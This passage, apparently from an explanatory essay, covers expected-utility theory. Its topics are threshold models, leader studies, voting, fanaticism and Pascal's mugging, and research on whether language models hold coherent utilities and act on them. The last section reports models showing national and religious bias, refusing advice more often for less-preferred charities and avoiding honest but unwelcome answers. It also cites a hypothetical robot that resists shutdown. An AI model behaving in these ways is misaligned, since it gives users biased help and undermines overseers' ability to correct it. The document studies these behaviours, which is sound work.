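compared with 0 for staying at home. With 5,000 protesters this is −5, and with 20,000 it is 2.5. Her threshold is therefore 10,000 protesters. She might stay at home for years and then join a protest one afternoon, with the same utility function throughout.

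Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used a similar idea to explain why nobody anticipates some major revolutions. People who dislike their government often hide it while the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Their silence makes the government look more popular than it is. An event that is unimportant in itself can then make the opposition look slightly larger, which persuades a few people to speak out. Others then follow their example, and a government that seemed unshakeable may collapse.

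Kuran published this theory in 1989, the year communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, and he later applied it to those revolutions. They surprised the leaders they removed, outside observers and even the participants. Kuran argued that the participants were surprised because each knew her own opinion of the government but not how many others shared it. When people conceal their thresholds, an observer can't draw up a list like Granovetter's beforehand.

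These models show that an act can have enormous and unpredictable effects even if everyone maximises expected utility. They don't establish that people in real crowds do so, because anger or habit could also give someone a threshold. Kuran's explanation is easier to apply after a revolution than before one, since it implies that a secure government and one close to collapse may look the same.

### Leaders' deaths and economic growth

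Models show how one person could matter, but measuring how often individuals do matter requires data. Countries often change leaders because of how things are going, so if a country's fortunes change under a new leader, the leader may not be the cause. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy.

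Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these leaders, 77 died in office from natural causes or accidents, and usable growth figures were available for 57 of them. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the average in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Since growth varies a great deal anyway, they then checked whether it changed more around these deaths than it normally would.

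Jones and Olken found that the variance of the changes in economic growth after leaders died was 31% larger than they would have expected if leaders made no difference. This implies that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would make a country about 16% richer after ten years. The average change after a death was close to zero, because growth rose after some deaths and fell after others. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after he died. The effect was larger for autocrats, at 2.1 percentage points, and Jones and Olken could not detect one for democratic leaders.

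The difference between autocracies and democracies is the least secure of these findings. *Is newer better* (2009) repeated the analysis with a revised version of the growth data. The overall effect remained significant for the period beginning immediately after the death, but the effect for autocrats did not, and an effect for democratic leaders appeared. Jones and Olken replied that their original results still held if they used a different statistical test or filled in the countries missing from the new data. The reversal is still a reason for caution, particularly because the original sample included only 22 democratic leaders.

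Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, also worried that a sudden death might disrupt the economy whoever took over, which would exaggerate the importance of leaders. They used every leader for whom they had data, with growth figures from 1876 to 2010, to test whether growth followed the leaders' actual periods in office. They shuffled the order of each country's leaders 1,000 times, keeping the length of each leader's time in power. The real periods accounted for 27.5% of the variation in growth, and the shuffled ones for 24.4% on average. Only three of the shuffles accounted for more than the real order.

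Berry and Fowler estimated from this gap that differences between leaders explain about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. Again, a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. They found little evidence of an effect in countries that had always been democracies, perhaps because elections there tend to produce leaders of similar quality.

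These studies are good evidence that who leads a country can matter. They don't measure the effect of single unlikely acts, since a leader influences growth through years of decisions. They also don't show how leaders decide, because replacing one expected-utility maximiser with another who has different goals or beliefs could change a country's growth as much as replacing a calculating leader with an impulsive one.

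### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

Assassination attempts are closer to what the critics have in mind, since an assassin tries to change history with one act. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares successful and failed attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. Once an attack is under way, whether the leader dies is partly luck. Comparing countries with and without attempts would be misleading, because attempts may be more common in countries already in trouble.

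Jones and Olken found that, on average, successful assassinations of autocrats led to sustained moves towards democracy. This result generally holds under other reasonable ways of classifying a country's institutions. They also found that assassinations affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts. They conclude that small sources of randomness can have a pronounced effect on history.

The comparison also shows why we can't judge whether an act was justified by its result. Suppose two assassins with the same beliefs and goals make the same plan to kill different leaders, but a gust of wind saves one leader. Only one assassin changes history, but both attempts had the same expected utility, so by the theory's standards either both decisions were rational or both were irrational.

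### The acts that nobody remembers

Famous acts of defiance give a poor idea of how well defiance usually works. In an invented example, 1,000 people in responsible jobs ignore their instructions because of a hunch. In 900 cases this makes no difference, in 90 it causes an accident, and in 10 it prevents a disaster. The 10 people who prevented disasters become heroes, while the 90 who caused accidents are recorded as negligent in accident reports, if at all. Someone who knew only the famous cases would conclude that people should trust their hunches, although following them did harm nine times as often as good. Whether the defiance was worthwhile overall would depend on how bad the accidents and disasters were.

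People who prevent disasters by following procedure are easy to forget. A history of nuclear near-misses that focused on officers who broke the rules would leave out the occasions when ordinary checks were enough, such as the false alarms from American warning systems in June 1980.

Even when we know the results, we may give individuals too much credit for them. Berry and Fowler found that mayors' periods in office seemed to account for 61% of the variation in employment growth across large American cities, but they got the same figure after shuffling the order of the mayors. Easterly and Pennings (2017), in *Shrinking dictators*, found a similar problem with national leaders. If growth is four percentage points higher under one leader than under another, their best estimate is that the leader made a difference of only half a point to one point. Most of the rest is luck or something about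 the country.

To compare human judgement with an expected-utility maximiser in situations like Petrov's, we would need to know how often people override alarms correctly and how often they ignore real ones, then test the machine on the same alarms. Petrov's decision is a single case showing that a person can be right to distrust a warning system. We can't infer from it how often a person would be right, or whether a machine with a good estimate of the false-alarm rate would do better.

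## How the theory treats very small chances of very large outcomes

In threshold models of revolt, one more protester usually changes nothing but occasionally helps bring down a government. Similarly, a single vote in a large election almost never decides who wins, but when it does, the result affects millions of people. An expected-utility maximiser multiplies the tiny probability by the enormous stake, which produces some of the theory's most disputed advice.

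### The value of one vote

One vote decides a US presidential election only if the voter's state would otherwise tie and the winner needs that state's electoral votes. A week before the 2008 election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin used forecasts for each state to estimate this chance (*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, 2009). They put it at 1 in 60 million for the average voter and about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote was most likely to matter.

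The Monkey Cage's *Why it can be rational to vote* (2018) considers a voter who thinks her candidate would improve life for the average American by the equivalent of $100. For 300 million people, that comes to $30 billion.

| Voter | Chance of deciding the election | Expected gain to the voter | Expected gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 in 60 million | $0.0000017 | $500 |
| In the four closest states | 1 in 10 million | $0.00001 | $3,000 |

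A selfish voter's expected gain from voting is at most a thousandth of a cent, so she should stay at home if voting takes any effort. But voting may be worthwhile for someone who cares about others. If voting takes $20 worth of her time, the average voter should vote as long as she values a dollar for someone else at more than four cents for herself.

These figures assume that she is right about the candidates. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that her candidate would make everyone $100 better off and a 40% chance that he would make everyone $100 worse off. The expected gain per person is then $20, and the average vote is worth $100 instead of $500.

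A larger electorate doesn't weaken the expected-utility argument for voting. *Voting is Rational After All* (Naked Capitalism, 2008) quotes Andrew Gelman's explanation that the chance of casting the deciding vote falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, while the total benefit grows with the population, so the expected benefit of a vote stays about the same. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan add that turnout stabilises itself, because when fewer people vote, each vote is more likely to be decisive, which gives some non-voters a reason to vote.

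Other explanations of voting do not depend on changing the result. Steelman, in *The Paradox of Voting*, tells people to vote if they find it satisfying, but says they have no duty to, because one vote will almost certainly not affect anyone else's well-being. He suggests an hour of volunteer work instead. Moses Shayo and Alon Harel have written about "non-consequentialist" voting, and Nicholas Janetos about voting as a signal of education.

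Steelman could agree with Edlin and colleagues about the probabilities, but they disagree about whether a remote chance of helping 300 million people is a reason to act. If the $500 figure is right, an hour of volunteering would rarely do as much good as voting, though Steelman's advice may be sound in a state where one party is sure to win. The calculation shows that voting can maximise expected utility, but not that people vote for this reason. Edlin and colleagues predict lower turnout in less important elections, but people who vote for satisfaction might also find those elections less satisfying.

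### A game with infinite expected value

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. An agent who maximised expected money would pay any price to play, although three-quarters of players win $4 or less and only 1 in 512 wins more than $1,000.

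Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility avoids this result. If the utility of a prize is its natural logarithm, the game is exactly as good as receiving $4 for certain. But Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, note that the problem returns for any utility function without an upper limit if the prizes are large enough. This point goes back at least to Karl Menger in 1934. With logarithmic utility, prizes of about $7, $55, $2,981 and $8.9 million for the first four tosses have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and if the prizes continue in this way, the expected utility is infinite.

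This version of the game violates the continuity axiom. The axiom requires some probability of playing to be exactly as good as a certain $10, but every probability above zero has infinite expected utility. The game also leads to a strange preference between two separate games with the same prizes. The agent knows beforehand that the two are equally good, but whatever the first one pays, she would rather give up the winnings and play the second.

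### Pascal's mugging

Large finite rewards can cause similar trouble. In "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a fantastic reward the next day. Suppose Pascal would lose 10 units of utility by giving up the wallet, and he thinks there is a 1 in a quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise. He should then hand it over for any promised reward worth more than 10 quadrillion units. If Pascal's utility has no upper limit and he trusts every promise equally, the mugger only has to name a large enough reward.

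Philosophers call this kind of preference fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the view that, for any finite value v and any probability above zero, some finite value V is large enough that a chance of V at that probability is better than v for certain. The paper's main example is a donor with $2,000. She can give it to a malaria charity, which will certainly save one life, or to research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. If she maximises the expected total value of all lives, she should fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the malaria charity would save a billion people.

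Expected-utility theory does not by itself imply fanaticism, because a utility function can have an upper limit. Without such a limit, Buchak's risk-weighted theory doesn't prevent fanaticism. An agent with r(p) = p² gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of one in a trillion, but she still accepts the gamble once the prize is more than a trillion times as good as the certain outcome. An expected-utility maximiser would accept it at more than a million times.

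### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks. In their example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
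|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks worthwhile, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must be reckless, timid or intransitive. A reckless theory favours taking all the swaps, and recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. Under a timid theory, at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Under an intransitive theory, each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. A follower of this theory who prefers the first ticket to the last has circular preferences, which expose her to a money pump.

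An agent with bounded utility is timid. Suppose the utility of n more years is n/(n + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. She accepts five swaps, which give her a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years and an expected utility of 0.994016. She refuses the sixth, for a 99.4% chance of a million years. She would refuse it however many years the devil added, because even a utility of 1 would give her an expected utility of only 0.994015.

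### Lives in ancient Egypt

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism. He doubts the intuition against it, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to let irrelevant facts affect their decisions.

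Suppose someone cares about the total number of good lives that ever exist and uses the same bounded function as the devil's customer, but with lives in place of years. She can choose X, which will almost certainly create 900,000 good lives, or Y, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating 100,000.

| | Lives (99.4% chance) | Lives (0.1% chance) | Lives (0.5% chance) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
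| X | 900,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.99389 |
| Y | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.00100 |
| X, counting ancient Egypt | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.99390 |
| Y, counting ancient Egypt | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.99401 |

X is plainly better. But suppose there may have been 100,000 good lives in ancient Egypt if and only if X would succeed. Her choice can't affect those lives, but they count towards the total, so she now prefers Y. The coincidence is contrived, but Wilkinson argues in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that present decisions should not depend on such facts.

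Someone could reject fanaticism and still ignore anything she knows about the past, but she then has a different problem, which Wilkinson illustrates with the ancient Indus Valley. If she is unsure in a certain way about how good life there was, she has to prefer a long shot to a safe option. Yet she knows that she would no longer prefer the long shot, whatever archaeologists discovered about the valley.

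Jeffrey Russell's *On two arguments for fanaticism* (2023) shows that fanatics can't always ignore distant events either. His example is a St Petersburg game that creates lives instead of paying dollars. Under option H, the game is played if a coin lands heads, and under option T, it is played if the coin lands tails. Otherwise, no lives result. H and T are equally good. Russell then supposes that the number of lives in a distant galaxy happens to match the result of H.

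| Total lives, counting the galaxy | ½ chance | ¼ chance | ⅛ chance | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 4 | 8 | … |
| T | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |

T is now better, because it replaces a half chance of no lives with a half chance of two. Wilkinson accepts that this defeats the simplest version of his argument, but thinks a more careful version succeeds. Russell finds neither of the arguments he examines persuasive and leaves open whether fanaticism is true. An agent who maximises the expected number of lives has this difficulty only with infinite games, whereas the bounded function gave a strange answer to a simple choice. This favours fanaticism, but only slightly for anyone who finds odd answers about Egypt easier to accept than giving Pascal's mugger the wallet.

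### An upper limit on utility

A bounded utility function gives the St Petersburg game a finite value. It can also keep Pascal from handing his wallet to a mugger who promises him a vast reward. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the wallet is worth one billionth on that scale, Pascal refuses any offer that he thinks has less than a 1 in a billion chance of being honest. Bounded utility also satisfies the continuity axiom.

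If utility has an upper limit, an agent close to that limit becomes extremely cautious. Beckstead and Thomas describe a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the limit, the agent chooses the first toss, giving up the chance of all the extra years to avoid the risk of one extra second of misery.

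Bounded utility doesn't rule out all strange long shots either. Imagine a utopia whose history seems to have been just as good. If that history is real, total value is close to the limit, so a policy that modestly benefits everyone alive adds almost nothing. But there is a remote chance that an earlier generation faked the records to hide a terrible past. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if they did, may then have higher expected utility than the one that helps everyone.

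A limit on utility is easier to accept for one person's extra years of life than for other people's lives. It is especially hard to accept for suffering, since another miserable life seems no less bad when there have already been many.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in a 1714 letter that people treat very small probabilities as zero. With a cut-off of one in a million, only the first 19 tosses of the St Petersburg game count, so the game is worth $19. A cut-off also lets Pascal refuse the mugger who promises him a vast reward in exchange for his wallet. Bradley Monton defends a cut-off by arguing that people live only once, and not long enough to expect their long shots to pay off. Wilkinson finds this argument somewhat convincing for choices about one's own life, but less so for moral choices, because many people make them and some of their long shots will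 succeed.

The effect of ignoring probabilities below a cut-off depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is also a tiny chance of each of the countless ways those years could go. Beckstead and Thomas consider a version that avoids this problem, in which the agent ignores the best and worst extremes of a gamble except to break ties. But she then prefers one good life with a probability just above the cut-off to 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below it.

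Small risks can also add up. Suppose a railway's safety check removes a 1 in 10 million chance of a death on each journey. Over a billion journeys, it saves about 100 lives. A manager who applied the one-in-a-million cut-off to each journey would drop the check, but one who applied it to all the journeys together would keep it. Under the same cut-off, every voter in 2008 would have had to ignore the chance of deciding the election, even in New Mexico and however much was at stake.

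### Less trust in larger promises

Pascal could instead trust the mugger less as the promise grows. Suppose he thinks the chance of receiving a reward of N units is 1 in N². A promise of 1,000 units then has an expected value of 0.001 units, and a promise of a million has an expected value of 0.000001, so raising the offer makes it less attractive. Pascal keeps his wallet without putting an upper limit on his utility or ignoring any probability.

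As Bales pointed out, an AI could be similarly suspicious of a swindler who offered it infinite value for £100. But it would still be interested in remote possibilities, so it might spend the £100 on some other tiny chance of infinite value.

Distrust doesn't help with the devil's tickets or the St Petersburg game, where the odds are known. It can also cause people to dismiss real dangers. Someone who automatically considers a threat less likely the more people it would affect will need much stronger evidence of an asteroid that could kill eight billion people than of one that could destroy a village, even if the same telescope detected both.

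### Evidence that never changes the decision

An expected-utility maximiser normally adapts to new evidence, because the evidence changes its probabilities. If its utility is unbounded, new evidence may not change its choices. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who is reckless about finite goods, and thinks an infinite good better still, will prefer any chance of the infinite good to any finite good. They imagine that our descendants are almost sure infinite value is impossible, and must divide their resources between building a utopia and searching for a way to create infinite value. Reckless descendants would probably spend nearly everything on the search. Each failure would make them more certain that the search was hopeless, but they would continue unless their probability of success fell to exactly zero.

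A probability cut-off would let them stop the hopeless search, but it is rigid in a different way, because no increase in the stakes can change the decision once the probability is below it. Under the same rule, the New Mexico voter would stay at home.

The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) responds to Beckstead and Thomas by rejecting the demand for a single rule. It treats decision theory as a tool people can set aside when it leads to paradox or bad results. Someone could then vote and still refuse the mugger. But she would have to rely on her own judgement about small probabilities, and in another experiment that Wilkinson cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

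## Whether a utility function fits what language models say they prefer

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between outcomes, as they do with people, and check whether one utility function fits the answers. For large models, one usually fits well, even though training adjusts the billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces without specifying how good each outcome is. The evidence that models act on those utilities is much weaker.

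### From paired choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out a method that later studies have reused. They describe two outcomes to a model, such as receiving a kayak and receiving a pet parrot, label them A and B, and ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model may answer only "A" or "B". They usually give each prompt ten times because the answer can vary, and they also swap the order of the outcomes because some models tend to pick a particular label. They then calculate how often the model chose each outcome, as a percentage.

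The next step is to find utilities that explain the percentages. In a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next. It follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z.

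Suppose the kayak has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.64, and the parrot has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.36. The gap between the means is 0.6, and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the language model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(0.6), or 73%. If both variances were 0.05 and the means stayed the same, the probability would be 97%. A computer searches for the means and variances whose predictions best match the observed percentages.

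With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them, concentrating on outcomes that they had seldom compared and whose utilities seemed close.

The traveller's utilities for Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam came from her choices between gambles. Here the gaps between the model's utilities come from how consistently it picks one outcome over another, so they do not necessarily show which risks it would accept.

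The good fit is not automatic. Some utility function fits any behaviour if we may redescribe the outcomes afterwards, but the researchers fix the descriptions beforehand and give each outcome only one mean and one variance to account for all its comparisons. If a model answered at random, the fitted utilities would not help predict choices left out of the fit.

### What the 2025 measurements found

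Mazeika and colleagues applied the method to 23 models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and larger models also had fewer circular preferences. A model answering at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. By this measure, there would be few chances to exploit them with a money pump.

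The researchers then treated gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, as further outcomes and measured their utilities in the same way. In larger models, a gamble's utility was closer to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. This also held when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as in a gamble on which party will win the next US presidential election. This is better evidence for expected utility than the lack of circular preferences, because the fitting procedure does not force a gamble's utility to equal that average. However, the average error can be small even if a model consistently seeks or avoids risk.

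Another test asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. That goes further than the result, since naming a painting takes no effort and has no consequences. They could also predict the utilities from a model's internal activity, and more accurately in larger models. This shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it to decide what to do.

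All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe systems that newer ones have long since overtaken.

The most disturbing finding was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, seemed to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones. To calculate such exchange rates, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

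If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between their lives is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. If the difference in b is 1.15, one life from the favoured country is worth about 1.8 from the other when a is 2, and about ten when a is 0.5. A model that responds only weakly to the number of lives will therefore have extreme exchange rates even if it only mildly favours one country. The ratio of ten to one is a correct reading of the curve, but it may overstate the strength of the preference in the model's choices.

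### Whether forced choices create the preferences

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that GPT-4o ranked countries only because it had to choose. They asked it to compare lives from the same countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, much as before. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison. They concluded that the question's format largely creates such answers.

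The ranking could still reflect real preferences despite the neutral answers. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country if asked outright. Similarly, a prejudiced employer might say that all applicants are equal but show the prejudice when forced to pick one. But the neutral answers limit what we can predict from the ranking, because outside these experiments a model can often decline to choose.

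Mazeika and colleagues considered a related worry, that some models pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money whichever option came first, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it always took the car. They interpret always picking "A" as how a model expresses indifference when it has no neutral option. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50% preference, and this made the fitted utilities more accurate across a wide range of models. If they are right, a model indifferent between countries should have come out near 50% for each pair, so the forced choices probably did pick up some bias between countries.

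The car example doesn't establish indifference, however. An agent with a preferential gap between $3,000 and a car could also take $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. To tell indifference from a gap, we would have to improve one option slightly, for example by offering $3,010. The fitted model can't represent a gap anyway. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends" instead of choosing an option. This comes closer to separating indifference from a gap, although "Depends" might only mean that the question left out something important.

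Mazeika and colleagues also repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels and in the middle of long programming tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little. This suggests that wording has little effect, but a high correlation between versions can come mostly from easy comparisons, such as a kayak against an asteroid impact, where almost any phrasing would give the same ranking.

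Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar used harder comparisons in *Incoherent Values?*, published in June 2026. They took outcomes from the 2025 study and, with a language model's help, wrote three better and three worse versions of each. This produced seven-step ladders, of which they kept 100 after checking that the steps were in a sensible order. They then had models choose between each step and the same 30 other outcomes. A model should choose a better version of an outcome over a kayak, for example, at least as often as it chooses a worse version over the kayak. The table gives the share of comparisons between a ladder and another outcome in which the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the question in writing before it answered.

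| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model did worse than the mid-sized one both times. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, and that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy.

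Their measure is strict in that a model fails if it chooses one step 10 times out of 20 and the next step 9 times, but lenient in that a model passes if it never chooses any version of the outcome. The results are compatible with the low rate of circles in 2025, because three outcomes picked at random will usually be far apart, whereas neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together. A model can have a stable ranking of kayaks, carbon taxes and asteroids and still rank two similar versions of the same tax inconsistently.

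### Working for a preferred cause

If a model wants the outcomes it ranks highly, it should put more effort into achieving them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first measured each model's utilities for saving people of different religions and nationalities, saving different kinds of animal, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject.

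*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiments, calls most of the rankings intuitively sensible. The models preferred saving more lives to saving fewer, and preferred elephants to cockroaches. But they also rated people from sub-Saharan Africa far above Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese into English. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular cause if the model's entry won. For each task, the model wrote one entry for a cause from the top third of its ranking and another for a cause from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without knowing the causes.

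The researchers used the same procedure to compare other prompts.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Share of wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked cause | Low-ranked cause | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
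| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The first result could be due to chance. A small effect is still possible, but none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable one. Telling the models to try hard raised quality in 25 of the 28, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing the essays.

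An expected-utility maximiser with the fitted utilities would probably behave differently. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60% but lowers utility by 0.3 units. The effort is worthwhile for a cause worth 5 units, where it brings 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units, but not for a cause worth 1 unit, where it brings only 0.1. If effort did not lower utility, the maximiser would do its best for both causes and the judges would see no difference. But then telling it to try hard would not have improved its performance.

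A defender of the fitted utilities could reply that the models didn't believe the sponsor's money was real. If a model thought there was only a 1% chance that it was, extra effort for the better cause would bring 0.005 units, and a maximiser wouldn't bother. This is possible, but the models did respond to what their work would fund, because they did worse work for harmful causes. Zhou and Ackerman chose those causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. That training may make a model hold back whenever it recognises a harmful purpose, without weighing the result against anything else.

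Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models of the time, because of the cost. Their conclusion is well supported for the seven models and four tasks they tested, but less so for systems that work towards a goal for hours.

### Which behaviour the preferences predict

In other settings, a model's stated preferences do predict what it does. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, asked five leading models to choose between 72 possible recipients of donations. The models then gave advice or did tasks in separate conversations, without being told to act on their preferences.

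| Behaviour | Link with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Recommending one of two recipients | Very strong in all five models (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly better for preferred recipients in two models, slightly worse in one, no clear link in two |
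| Longer tasks with web search and programming tools | None found |

The link between stated preferences and advice is so strong partly because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The refusals are more informative because a model that declines to answer isn't stating a preference. Someone who asks about an unpopular charity may get less help without ever learning why.

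The effect on reading questions was tiny. The model with the clearest difference answered 88.9% correctly for its least-preferred recipient and 89.5% for its favourite. For the longer tasks, Slama and colleagues had too few trials to rule out a small effect. They suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their other preferences, or that the preferences are shallow associations rather than goals. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, but if helpfulness training is suppressing the preferences, they could reappear in a model with less of it.

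*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the other side. Each of the 20 models it tested had to carry out the task it chose, so its choices had consequences. In one experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. They chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another, models chose which of two questions to answer. A model would typically pick the most popular type of question over the least popular 97% of the time. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

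Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones, as the 2025 study did. This conflicts with Ajayi and colleagues' finding that the largest GPT-5.4 model was less coherent than a smaller one. But Ajayi and colleagues compared only three sizes of one model, while Wang and colleagues compared models from ten developers with a much wider range of ability.

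These preferences affect behaviour, because the model does the task it picks. But they are only about which task the model does next, whereas most of the outcomes in the other studies were events in the wider world. A model that picks metaphors over alphabetical lists may still do nothing to bring about an event it says it prefers, such as the introduction of a carbon tax.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) measured models' preferences with direct questions, then had the models play three social dilemmas, games in which a player's own payoff can conflict with what is good for others. The models' answers suggested more concern for other people and the environment than they showed in the games, where they favoured their own payoff. A model's play in one game helped predict its play in another.

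### Ranking outcomes and bringing them about

For most of the outcomes researchers have asked about, the language models in these studies rank outcomes consistently enough to predict their further answers and related advice, but the rankings seldom affect how well the models do their work. Similarly, a film critic can rank a thousand films consistently and never try to influence which films get made. Her ranking is genuine and predicts what she will recommend, but it doesn't predict how she will spend her day.

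The arguments about dangerous maximisers apply only to an agent that acts on its ranking of outcomes. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it acts to win more games. A model that only answers that winning is better than losing has no such tendency. The measured preferences of current models are therefore weak evidence that the models will pursue the outcomes they rank highly, and better evidence of bias in the advice they give.

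Language models may still be maximising something despite the gap, since a system can behave like a maximiser without calculating. A different utility function that rewards following instructions might fit the models' essays. It would explain why telling them to try hard worked but offering them a cause didn't. But it wouldn't be the function that fits their answers, and researchers would have to test it on new tasks before relying on it.

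Even if a model did act on a known utility function, its past behaviour might not reveal what it would do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for agents that choose the best action according to an internal model of the world. In one example, a medical AI has learned exactly how well two treatments work, and it recommends the one that succeeds in 60% of patients over the one that succeeds in 40%. That choice might not reveal which treatment it would recommend to patients who are taking another drug that changes their blood pressure.

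| What the AI believes about the new patients | First treatment succeeds | Second treatment succeeds | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One possible internal model | 20% | 80% | Second |
| Another possible internal model | 80% | 40% | First |

Both internal models fit everything the AI has seen and done so far, and in both the AI's goal is to cure as many patients as possible. An observer who knew that goal and had watched every earlier decision still couldn't predict which treatment the AI would recommend.

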